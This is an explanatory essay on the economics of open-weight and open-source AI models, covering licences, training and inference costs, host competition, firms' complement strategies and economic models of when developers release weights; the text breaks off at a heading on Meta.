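# The political economy of open-weight and open-source AI models: who releases them, who benefits, and who controls the frontier

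## What is released when a model is "open", and why it matters economically

Developers distribute large AI models in two main ways. Some, such as the American company Anthropic, keep the trained model on machines they control and sell access to it. Others, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China and Nvidia in the United States, publish the model as a file that anyone can download, run and alter. A few do both, such as OpenAI, which sells its best models and has given away lesser ones. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the software analyst firm RedMonk, counts 51% of the 96 models the firm tracks as open in some form. The political economy of open models concerns who pays for something that anyone may copy, and who earns money from it afterwards. The answers depend on what a developer releases and on what each step of making and running a model costs.

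### Weights, training and inference

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. When a user types a question, the program splits the text into tokens, each roughly a word or part of one, and passes them through many layers of multiplication by the weights. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This process, called inference, leaves the weights unchanged.

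Training comes earlier and produces the weights. The developer starts with random weights, has the program predict the next token in a body of text, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a model that continues text well, and further training on worked examples and graded answers turns it into an assistant. Training takes large clusters of chips weeks or months. Arcee AI, a small Silicon Valley company, bet much of its remaining cash on one open-weight model whose main training run lasted 33 days, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*.

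Developers release an open-weight model's weights as an ordinary computer file. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the file), and the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive. Running the model is harder, because the chips have to hold the weights in fast memory while they calculate. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whether a model is available from whether people have the means to use it. It estimates that running DeepSeek V3, a leading open-weight model at the time, takes eight Nvidia H200 chips at about $32,000 each, or $256,000 before the cost of servers. Each of those chips holds 141 gigabytes, so Kimi K3's file would fill eleven of them. Most people who use the largest open-weight models therefore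 buy access from a host, a company that runs the model on its own hardware, instead of downloading the model themselves.

Customers can use a closed model only through the developer's own service or a cloud company that the developer has authorised. They send text through an app or an API, a channel by which one program calls another, and pay by the token for what they send and receive. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists prices of $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output for the company's strongest generally available model, so a request with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output costs 12 cents. Anthropic can impose the other terms on the page because nobody else has the weights; a customer with a copy could ignore them all. It doubles the price for a faster mode and adds a tenth for inference that stays in the United States. It also keeps traffic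 for 30 days by default for safety monitoring and diverts many queries on biology and cybersecurity to weaker models.

### Degrees of openness

A developer can publish a model's weights and still sell access to the model. DeepSeek does both, and under a policy of 3 December 2026 it approves the hosted service and the download separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A model's components can also differ in openness, and the framework in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* grades data, code, weights and documentation separately. For economic questions, four degrees of openness cover most cases.

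| Degree | What outsiders can get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Answers only, through an app or API | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |
| Open weights, custom licence | Weights, with conditions for some users | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) |
| Open weights, permissive licence | Weights for any use, resale included | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and training code | K2 Horizon (Institute of Foundation Models, Abu Dhabi) |

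The permissive licences come from ordinary software. The two common ones, MIT and Apache 2.0, let anybody use, change, sell and pass on the work as long as the notice stays attached. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, lists DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 under MIT, and OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, in his lecture *Open Language Models* (2026). A newer licence, OpenMDW, covers weights, data and code together. The same developer may use different terms for different models. RedMonk notes that Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache 2.0 but the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under a commercially restrictive licence. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under MIT in June 2026, but its successor, GLM-5.3, came two months later with a required security review for companies above $10 billion.

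A custom licence usually opens with the same broad grant and then restricts it. The text on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page is typical. A company that sells model access to third parties, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, needs a separate agreement before any commercial use. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Internal use, such as a bank running Kimi K3 for its own staff, is exempt from both conditions. The burden therefore falls on firms that would compete with Moonshot's own API, such as a large cloud company that wants to resell the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro carries the same two conditions, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Other custom licences restrict what people may do with the model. Meta's Llama licences include an acceptable-use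 policy, and the terms for Gemma 1 to 3 allowed Google to restrict use remotely, a power it gave up when Gemma 4 moved to Apache 2.0.

It is uncertain how enforceable these licence terms are. Courts have tested few of them, as Lambert points out, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights. If it does not, a licence may bind only those who accepted it as a contract, and someone who got the weights from a third party might have no obligations to the developer.

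K2 Horizon, a family of six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, is at the open end of the scale. MBZUAI (2026), the Abu Dhabi university that houses the Institute of Foundation Models, launched it in September. The release includes the training data, the code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. The institute's founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters that researchers can use these to retrace how the models were developed (*Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*). Nvidia's Nemotron models are slightly less open because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their training data.

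### What "open source" requires

Many developers and journalists call all downloadable models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998, uses the term more narrowly. Its Open Source AI Definition (version 1.0, 2024) requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose without permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make these freedoms usable in practice, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

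A developer has to share the data itself only where the law allows, and has to say where others can find or buy any that is public or on sale. It has to describe in detail any data it cannot share, such as medical records.

Volunteers tested the definition on existing models, and the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports the results as a learning exercise, not as certification. Five models passed, including Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo from Ai2, a nonprofit institute in Seattle. Three more, including BLOOM, would probably have passed with different legal terms. Meta's Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. A model can fail because its terms are too restrictive or because parts are missing, and most of today's permissively licensed models fail because of missing parts. GLM-5.2's MIT licence grants every freedom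 on the list, but Z.ai has released the weights without the training data and code behind them. Kimi K3's terms are enough to disqualify it, because they require users above a revenue threshold to ask permission.

Some critics find even this test too lenient. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) argued that training data are a neural network's source code, because developers program the network with them, and that a definition that lets developers withhold some of the data makes no sense. He suspected that companies wanting both secrecy and the open-source label had taken control of the process of writing the definition. The Open Source Initiative replies that people who modify a trained model seldom go back to the original data, and that requiring all of it would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The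 Initiative is right about modification, but its reply is weaker for people who want to study a model, because a description of the data is a poor substitute for the data.

Both camps accept that no one can rebuild a model from its weights alone, and this is the point that matters economically. A company that wants to run a model, or to fine-tune it (train it a little further on its own examples), needs little beyond the weights. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) observes that such users would gain little from knowing how the weights were produced. A rival laboratory that hopes to train the next version also needs the training data and code, which a developer that publishes only weights keeps to itself.

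### A large fixed cost, a small running cost and free copies

Training a model is a fixed cost. The developer pays it before serving any customers, and it stays the same however many answers the model produces. Inference, or running the model, is a marginal cost, incurred with each answer and mostly for chips and electricity. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

Write *F* for the cost of training, *c* for the cost of producing a million tokens, and *Q* for the number of millions of tokens sold over the model's life. The developer's average cost per million tokens is then

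*F*/*Q* + *c*

and it has to charge at least this much on average to break even. Take invented round figures: a training cost of $100 million, sales of 50 trillion tokens, and a running cost of $1 per million. Training then adds $2 to each million tokens, and the lowest price that covers everything is $3. A host that downloaded the same weights has no *F* to recover. It breaks even at $1.

Like a large model, ordinary software is expensive to develop and free to copy, but a word processor runs on the buyer's own computer at almost no cost. A large model needs expensive chips to produce every answer. Giving away the weights makes the design free but doesn't reduce the running cost, so someone, not necessarily the developer, still collects money each time the model runs. RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, on the developer's difficulty: "If I spent billions to build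 it, I wouldn't give it away."

### How hosts compete the price down

Solaiman and colleagues calculate a host's running cost by multiplying the number of chips by the hourly price of each, then dividing by the rate at which the chips produce responses. Suppose eight chips rent for $3 an hour each and together generate 24 million tokens an hour. The host spends $24 an hour, or $1 per million tokens. If customers use only half of that capacity, the cost doubles to $2 per million. Much of a host's skill therefore lies in keeping its chips busy and getting more tokens out of each.

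When several hosts offer the same permissively licensed model, the weights are identical, so none can claim a better model. If one charges $3 and its costs are $1, another can charge $2.50, win the first one's customers and still make a profit. The undercutting continues until the price only just covers the chips, the electricity and a normal return on the money invested in them. The developer can sell access through its own API, but it has to match that price, which leaves nothing to pay for training. Large customers also limit the price, since they can rent chips and run the model themselves.

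DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, under the MIT licence in January 2025. The licence allowed cloud providers to offer it independently of DeepSeek and businesses to install it on their own machines, as Inc. Russia notes. By contrast, most hosts of Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched the developer's own prices of $3 for input and $15 for output on the day the weights came out, Willison found. Seven providers were already listed that day on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to competing hosts. Matching prices are what one would expect if hosts above the licence's revenue threshold need Moonshot's agreement before they can sell the model. However, the evidence covers only one day, and a model of that size is expensive to run, so the hosts may have had little room to charge less.

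Even under a permissive licence, the price does not immediately fall to the cost of the hardware. Hosts differ in speed, reliability and the country where they keep data, and some customers pay extra for these things. The developer also has a head start. Moonshot sold Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API from 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, so it had no rival host for twelve days. RedMonk estimates that Chinese developers typically wait 10 to 14 days before publishing weights. The cost of the hardware here means what a host pays to use chips, which can be far more than the chips cost to make. When chips are scarce, competition among hosts removes the developer's margin but does not reduce the chip owner's.

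### Timeline of releases

Each date is when the weights became public, and most follow Lambert's chronology. The exact day for LLaMA comes from Young (2026), *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, the day for Olmo 3 from Ai2's *Olmo 3*, and the day for Kimi K3 from The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. The DeepSeek entry for October 2026 comes from Brand and Lambert (2026), *Latest open artifacts (#25)*.

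| Date | Model |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | GPT-2, full version (OpenAI) |
| 24 February 2023 | LLaMA (Meta) |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta) |
| December 2023 | Mixtral (Mistral) |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 (Meta) |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 (Alibaba) |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss (OpenAI) |
| 20 November 2025 | Olmo 3 (Ai2) |
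| February 2026 | GLM-5 (Z.ai) |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) |
| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) |
| 3 September 2026 | K2 Horizon (Institute of Foundation Models) |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 |
| 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) |

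## How a company profits from a model it gives away

When several hosts can offer the same weights, competition leaves the developer no margin to pay for training. A company can still profit if it also sells a complement, a product that people buy more of when models get cheaper. Chips and cloud services are the main complements of models because every answer uses them, no matter who trained the model.

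### The complement argument

The best-known statement of the argument is Joel Spolsky's 2002 essay *Strategy Letter V*, from Joel on Software. In one of his examples, cheaper flights to Miami bring more visitors and raise demand for hotel rooms, so hotel owners want flights to be cheap. Products are cheapest when many sellers offer versions that buyers cannot tell apart, so Spolsky concluded that "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements."

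He used this to explain why large companies with shareholders to satisfy were paying programmers to write free software. IBM was turning into a consulting firm, and clients have more to spend on consultants when business software is cheap. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell its server software.

The strategy can also backfire. When IBM designed its personal computer, it published the technical details so that other firms would make cheap add-in cards. They did, but manufacturers also used the documents to copy the whole computer. Much of the profit went to Microsoft, which had kept the right to license its operating system to all of them. Sun Microsystems sold hardware but promoted Java, a language whose programs run on any machine, which made Sun's own hardware easier to replace. Giving something away helps a company only if it keeps another product that competitors cannot easily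 copy. Spolsky admitted that such explanations can be too neat. He suspected that Netscape's managers had no strategy and had just gone along with their developers.

In *Open (?) AI* (2025), Matthew Leisten, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, built a mathematical model of a company's choice between opening its AI and keeping it closed. A "founder" trains a general-purpose AI model that can be adapted to specialised uses. If the founder keeps it closed, it designs every version itself and sells access. If the founder opens it, outside developers can adapt and run it without paying. Leisten finds that opening can still be more profitable, because outside developers adapt the AI model for free. According to the summary in *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026), this requires that the founder's other services, such as hosting, are profitable enough and that outsiders'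 applications bring those services more customers.

The founder's most profitable choice may not be best for everyone else. In Leisten's economic model, developers who adapt an open AI model make it more specialised than their neighbours would like, while a closed founder makes versions that are too general. Both arrangements produce more AI models than would be best for society.

### When release pays

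For a model that a company has already trained, release pays if

(share of the complement market × margin × added demand) + later benefits > lost sales of access + help to rivals

Added demand is the extra money that all customers spend on the complement because the weights are public, beyond what they would have spent if the model had been released in a closed version. The company's market share determines how much of this extra spending it receives, and its margin determines how much of that is profit. Later benefits include outsiders' improvements that the company can use in its next model. Lost sales of access are the profits the company could have made as the model's only seller, beyond what an ordinary host earns. Help to rivals is the future profit the company loses because competitors learn from the weights or adapt their own products to them.

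The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars over the model's life. Each company releases a model that increases spending on chips or cloud services by $1 billion.

| | Dominant chip maker | Mid-sized cloud company | Laboratory that sells only its model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added demand | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of the complement market | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Margin | 60% | 30% | none |
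| Profit on the complement | 480 | 30 | 0 |
| Later benefits | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Lost sales of access | 20 | 60 | 150 |
| Help to rivals | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| **Net result of release** | **+450** | **−20** | **−140** |

The chip maker does well almost regardless of which host wins the customers, because most hosts buy its chips. The cloud company also sells a complement to the model, but it loses money because nine-tenths of the added spending goes to other clouds. The laboratory has no complement, and release would pay only if the later benefits exceeded $180 million.

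The cloud company can do better if its licence forbids larger clouds to resell the model without an agreement. Suppose that, with fewer hosts competing, prices rise and added demand falls to $600 million, but the company's share of that demand rises to 40%. Its profit on the complement is then $72 million instead of $30 million, and release yields a net gain of $22 million.

The cost of training does not appear in the condition because the company has already paid it, whether or not it releases the model. It matters when a company decides whether to train a model in order to give it away. If training costs $100 million, the chip maker recovers it easily. The cloud company recovers only $82 million, even with the restrictive licence ($72 million plus $40 million of later benefits, less $30 million of help to rivals). It would release a model it had already built for another purpose, but it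 would not build one for release. It would do better to host models that other companies have paid to train.

Companies' behavior broadly fits the condition. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) found that companies are less likely to open a model the further it outperforms its rivals, which is when lost sales would be greatest. Large technology companies, which have the most other products to sell, are more likely to open theirs. However, Habibi's theoretical model predicts that as a firm's share of the compatible applications grows, it becomes more likely to open its model and then less likely, possibly because a firm that owns nearly all the applications has few outsiders to learn from.

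### Nvidia, Alibaba, Google and IBM

Five large companies that release weights each have something else to sell.

| Company | Sold alongside the model | Released | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | Nemotron weights and much of the training data | The rest of the data; its chip designs |
| Alibaba | Cloud services | Qwen weights, some under Apache 2.0 | Unrestricted commercial use of the largest Qwen 3.8-Max |
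| Google | Cloud services and advertising | Gemma, a family of small models | Gemini, its stronger closed models |
| IBM | Consulting and business software | Granite, models of up to 30 billion parameters | The paid services around them |
| Amazon | Cloud services and its own AI chips | Ergo weights | Resale by larger companies; the fastest way of running Ergo |

Nvidia most resembles the chip maker in the invented example. RedMonk points out that Nvidia's hardware profits can cover what Nemotron costs to develop. Nvidia also benefits from other companies' open models. When US officials floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models in July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded with a public letter against restrictions on open models, even though the Chinese ones compete with Nemotron. But closed models also run largely on Nvidia's chips, so a customer who switches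 from one to Nemotron may add nothing to Nvidia's sales. Nvidia gains when free weights lead people to use AI more, or when more companies buy their own hardware.

Alibaba licenses the small version of Qwen 3.8-Max permissively and the large version restrictively, which makes sense for a company that sells cloud services. Many customers can run the small version themselves, so Alibaba gives up little hosting income by letting anyone resell it. Developers who get used to Qwen may also later pay Alibaba to run something larger. The large version needs a rack of expensive chips, and most of its users will rent them. A permissive licence would let every other cloud provider compete for those customers.

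Google gives up little by releasing Gemma. It makes the models by distillation, training them on the outputs of Gemini, and they are small enough to run on local hardware. Few customers who need Gemini would settle for Gemma, so Google loses few sales. However, it also earns little cloud revenue from a model that runs on someone's laptop. RedMonk suggests that Google's advertising profits help to pay for its models, but this does not explain why Google gives Gemma away.

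IBM is still in the consulting business that Spolsky described in 2002. It intends Granite for specific tasks on a client's own premises, and such projects often require consultants and software as well as the model. RedMonk argues that relying on Granite also ties a client more closely to IBM than relying on another company's model would. IBM therefore probably gets a much larger share of the work on Granite projects than of AI consulting in general, which would make releasing the model worthwhile even if it added little to overall demand.

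RedMonk infers these motives from what the companies sell, not from evidence that releasing a model raised their sales. Google, IBM and Amazon are among RedMonk's clients.

### Amazon's change of course

Matt Garman of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was speaking at its annual re:Invent conference in late 2025 when he made his remark about not giving away a model that cost billions. Amazon launched its Nova 2 models at the same event, with the Pro version priced at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price* (2025). Customers can reach the Nova models only through AWS. At the next re:Invent, on 1 December 2026, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters.

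Garman's position had made sense for AWS, which had mostly delivered other companies' models and competed on cost and infrastructure (Axios' *Amazon's OpenAI deal aims to leapfrog Microsoft*, 2026). OpenAI paid to train the gpt-oss models, and AWS began selling access to them on Bedrock, its service for hosted models, as soon as they came out in August 2025 (Amazon's *OpenAI open weight models available today on AWS*). Bedrock also carries models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Amazon earned money on hosting, the complement to these models, without paying to train them or losing any sales of its own.

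By late 2026 that supply of free models looked less secure. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's AI division, said customers wanted American open-weight models because they were unsure about security, regulation and continued access to foreign ones (Anews, *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip*, 2026). In November a commission that advises Congress had recommended restricting new uses of Chinese models in sensitive applications unless they have independently evaluated safeguards. Moonshot's newer licences also require large hosts to negotiate an agreement. Meanwhile, demand was growing. Amazon's chief technology officer had said in July that companies were moving to cheaper open models to control costs (Nolan, *Companies are shifting toward cheaper open‑source AI models to rein in costs*, 2026).

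Amazon also sells time on its own AI chips, called Trainium. Matt Wood of AWS told ITPro that Amazon's engineers developed Ergo together with these chips to make inference cheap and fast (*AWS unveils Amazon Ergo, a new open-weight AI model*, 2026). On Bedrock, Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, and produces more than 400 tokens a second. A "Turbo" mode on a new chip system, still in limited preview, reaches about 2,200. A customer who downloads the weights can run them on other hardware, but the download doesn't include access to Amazon's newest chips.

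Self-hosting is also expensive. Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* notes that Amazon has not said what hardware Ergo needs. If each parameter takes one byte, the weights alone would nearly fill eight H200 chips, the same $256,000 of hardware that DeepSeek V3 needs. Most customers will therefore rent, and one reason to rent from AWS is that Amazon protects Bedrock customers against intellectual-property claims over Ergo's output, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026).

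Ergo's licence lets anyone run, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially, subject to an acceptable-use policy (Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*). But ABC Money reports that the licence also restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue, much as Kimi K3's does. Like the hypothetical cloud company, Amazon has accepted having fewer companies host its model in return for a larger share of the business.

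Amazon probably gave up few sales of access by giving Ergo away. On Amazon's own software-engineering test, Ergo scored 65.4, against 80.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 85.3 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (Amazon, 2026). Amazon could not have charged as much as OpenAI and Anthropic do for a model that far behind, even if it had kept Ergo closed. Customers who want a stronger model can still buy from AWS, which has the right to resell some OpenAI services.

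Garman's remark and the release of Ergo may not conflict. Amazon built Ergo in about six months, according to Business Today, and it may have cost far less than the billions Garman had in mind. Amazon says customers want the control that open weights give them, to run the model on their own hardware or train it further on their own data. That is compatible with a profit motive, since these customers might also buy services from AWS. It is too early to know how much new business Ergo will bring in.

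### Measuring the later benefits

Companies' product lines show little about how large the later benefits are. Jamison and Yu, economists at the University of Florida, tried to estimate their size using data from Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish and download open models. Their data cover 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. For each model, they counted how many developers built on it each month. They also scored its openness from 0 to 1 by averaging marks for weights, licence, data, architecture, fine-tuning and inference.

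Their analysis has two stages. The owner first chooses how open to make a model, and developers then choose which model to build on. For the second stage, Jamison and Yu estimated this equation:

ln(*s*/*s*₀) = 11.1*q* + 6.5*O* − 14.9*qO* − 0.13*p* + other terms

Here *s* is the share of developers who build on the model, and *s*₀ is the share who build on none of the models. The model's quality is *q*, measured from 0 to 1 by a benchmark index, its openness is *O*, and the price of access is *p*. The other terms include the owner, the month and the previous month's adoption.

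The estimated effect of openness on adoption is 6.5 − 14.9*q*, where *q* is quality, so it shrinks as quality rises and becomes negative above about 0.43. Changing from a non-commercial licence to the MIT licence adds one-sixth to the openness score. The equation predicts that this would nearly double the ratio *s*/*s*₀ for a model of median quality (0.17) but reduce it by about 30% for the best model in the data (0.575). Jamison and Yu suggest that the best models are too large for most developers to run themselves, which makes openness less useful to them. No model's openness score changed during the period, so the estimate comes from comparing different models, and other differences between them could account for some of the effect.

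Adoption may also help the owner improve its next model. An additional 100 developers building on one generation is associated with an increase of 0.05 in the quality of the next, which is large on a scale where the median is 0.17. But this estimate comes from only 62 pairs of successive models and is significant only at the 10% level. Good management may also explain part of the association, because a capable company would attract developers and would improve its models even without them.

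For the first stage, Jamison and Yu assume that each owner has chosen the most profitable degree of openness. At that point, the cost of making a model slightly more open equals the short-term and later benefits combined. They estimate that short-term benefits cover less than half of that cost, so later benefits must cover the rest.

The size of this estimate depends heavily on an assumption. Nobody can observe what openness costs a company, so Jamison and Yu calculate the cost by assuming that each developer who adopts a model is worth 2.5 units to the model's owner in the short run. When they use the resulting costs to estimate that value, they get 0.03, about 80 times less than they assumed. Repeating the calculation with the new value does not give a stable answer. Starting from 1 or 5 instead of 2.5 changes the estimates enormously, although later benefits remain the larger part each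 time. The evidence for that finding is therefore stronger than the evidence for the specific figure of "less than half".

The result also depends on the assumption that owners maximise profit. If a company publishes weights to please its government, or misjudges the costs, the method counts the shortfall as later benefits. Jamison and Yu also assume that a developer's short-term value to the owner does not depend on how open the model is. If openness makes developers more likely to buy cloud services, as the complement argument implies for some companies, the short-term benefits are larger than they estimate.

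Alibaba is the only company in the table above that is also in the paper's data. It is also the only owner whose estimated short-term value per developer is clearly above zero, at 0.62. The estimates for Meta (0.07) and Mistral (0.03) are close to zero, and DeepSeek's (0.38) is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The complement argument would predict this pattern, since Alibaba is the only one of the four with a large cloud business.

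## Why companies open some models and close others

Companies can change their release decisions within months. Meta gave away its Llama models, released their successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026, and published the weights of a version of it in October. OpenAI stopped publishing the weights of its language models and later started again. The complement argument alone cannot explain these reversals, because a company's other products change slowly. A developer's choice also depends on how easily its customers could leave and how far it is ahead of its rivals.

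### When customers learn to work with one model

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, analyse how a developer sets its price and its openness when a rival is about to arrive. The version of November 2026 has two periods and three companies. The incumbent is the only developer selling a model in the first period, and the entrant joins it in the second. The customer is a business that builds a product, such as a coding assistant, on a developer's model. Events happen in this order:

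1. The incumbent chooses a high or a low fee per unit of use, and a degree of openness. Openness covers everything that makes its model easier to adapt, including weights, documentation, tools and licence terms.
2. The customer decides how much work to put into adapting the model. More work makes a better product, which people use more.
3. The entrant offers an equally capable model at the low fee. The customer picks one of the two models for the second period and adapts it.

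The customer's experience with the incumbent's model makes further adaptation cheaper, but only if the customer stays. Material that the incumbent published, such as evaluation tools, also saves work for a customer who leaves, because some of it can be reused with the entrant's model. In the second period, both developers charge the low fee and are as open as possible, since neither has later business to protect. The customer therefore stays if

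*kQ*₁ ≥ *η*₁

Here *Q*₁ is how much people used the customer's product in the first period, *k* is how much the customer learns about the incumbent's model from each unit of use, and *η*₁ is the incumbent's openness in the first period. A lower fee leads the customer to do more adaptation, which raises *Q*₁. More openness also raises *Q*₁, but *Q*₁ rises more slowly than *η*₁, so the customer becomes more likely to leave.

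Xu and colleagues find that the incumbent's best choice is always one of three strategies. Under Harvest, it charges the high fee with maximum openness, earning what it can now and accepting that the customer will leave. Under Defend, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness just enough to retain the customer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee, which leads the customer to use the model more and learn more about it, so the incumbent can be more open than under Defend without losing the customer.

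The table applies their formulas to the values in their main example, where the customer earns 5 per unit of use, the two fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and maximum openness is 1.5.

| Learning (*k*) | Best strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | First-period use | Incumbent's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.21 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.36 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
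| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.1 | 9.0 |

Openness falls and then rises as learning gets stronger. When learning is weak (*k* = 0.10), experience ties the customer so loosely to the incumbent that the incumbent could keep the customer only with very low openness. It therefore chooses Harvest, which earns 7.8, over Defend, which would earn 6.8. At a *k* of about 0.19, the customer's second-period business becomes worth protecting, and openness drops from 1.5 to 0.32. Openness then rises slowly, because a customer who has learned more is less tempted by the entrant. At about 0.24, the incumbent cuts its fee and openness jumps to 1.14. Openness approaches its maximum again at 0.27, the top of the range that Xu and colleagues study.

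The harvest strategy combines a high fee with maximum openness. This is hard under a permissive licence, because other hosts would undercut the fee, and more realistic when the licence restricts resale. Xu and colleagues assume that the developer controls the price of access, and their main example is Alibaba selling Qwen through its own cloud. They also assume that the customer considers only current profit when deciding how much to adapt, but a customer who foresaw the lock-in might hold back or bargain for better terms.

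### The openness trap

If a government required the incumbent to be as open as possible, nothing would change under Harvest. Under Defend, openness would rise while the fee stayed the same, and welfare (the profits of all three companies plus the benefit to users) would increase. Under Dominate, the incumbent charges a low fee to keep the customer. With maximum openness it would lose the customer anyway, so it would switch to the high fee. If this reduced first-period use enough to lower total welfare, the result would be what Xu and colleagues call an openness trap.

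In the paper's example, when *k* is 0.265, the requirement raises openness only from 1.48 to 1.5, but the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5. First-period use falls from 5.6 to 3.1, second-period use barely rises, and welfare drops by about 7%.

With these values, the trap arises only in a narrow range, when *k* is above about 0.257. In that range, the incumbent would choose more than 90% of maximum openness without any requirement. When *k* is 0.25, Dominate is still the incumbent's best strategy, but requiring openness raises welfare by 6%.

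The trap also disappears if a little of the customer's experience with the incumbent's model carries over to the entrant's. Xu and colleagues give this carried-over learning its own coefficient, which only has to exceed about 0.005, compared with roughly 0.26 for learning about the incumbent's model. Above 0.018, Dominate disappears too. They cite a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that investments in prompts and automated workflows can make switching models costlier, so some lock-in is real. But a team that has prepared data and written tests for one model can probably reuse far more of that work with another than is needed to remove the trap.

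The welfare loss from compulsory openness also disappears if the incumbent's published material is less useful for adapting the entrant's model. If entering the market is costly, compulsory openness can even raise welfare by letting in a rival that the incumbent would otherwise have kept out. The requirement modelled here is more extreme than laws such as the EU's AI Act, which require documentation and summaries, some of which only regulators or business customers see.

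### When a subsidy raises the price

A government could instead pay part of the customer's fee for each unit of use. Xu and colleagues find that this can also backfire, because extra use is worth more to an incumbent that charges the high fee. In their example, with a low fee of 0.8, a subsidy of 0.5 and *k* at 0.184, the subsidy shifts the incumbent's choice from Dominate to Defend. The customer's payment per unit after the subsidy rises from 0.8 to 2.0, openness falls from 0.63 to 0.38, and first-period use falls by about 40%.

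This happens only when *k* is between about 0.180 and 0.187. Between about 0.050 and 0.066, the subsidy moves the incumbent from Defend to Harvest, and both developers, the customer and users gain, before counting what the government spends. At other values, the incumbent keeps its strategy and use increases. The harmful case may result partly from the assumption that only two fees are possible, since a developer that could raise its price gradually might not raise it so sharply. Xu and colleagues suggest looking at subsidies with conditions on both price and openness, but do not test whether these would work.

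### A larger lead makes release less attractive

Xu and colleagues assume the two developers' models are equally capable. Habibi studies what happens when one is better. In his theoretical model, a company with a new language model decides in each period whether to publish it, and it cannot undo publication. Publishing brings outside improvements that help the company's own products. Keeping the model closed lets the company sell access, but customers will pay only for the model's advantage over the best free alternative. The company therefore gains more from publishing when its lead over the best open model is small, and more from selling access once that lead passes a threshold.

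Data on 86 models fit this prediction. A model that leads the best open model by 10 points on a 100-point test of general knowledge is 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be released openly. Among models with the same lead, absolute quality makes almost no difference. Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to release a model openly than other for-profit developers with a similar lead. These are correlations, and the data predate the releases of 2025 and 2026.

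The threshold also affects what companies want from governments. In Habibi's theoretical model, a company with a small lead benefits if outside developers get better at improving open models, because it plans to use their work, while a company with a large lead benefits if they get worse. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation or Chinese open-weight models, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Habibi's model would predict this lobbying, but a company that sincerely feared misuse might ask for similar measures.

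### Meta opens, closes and reopens

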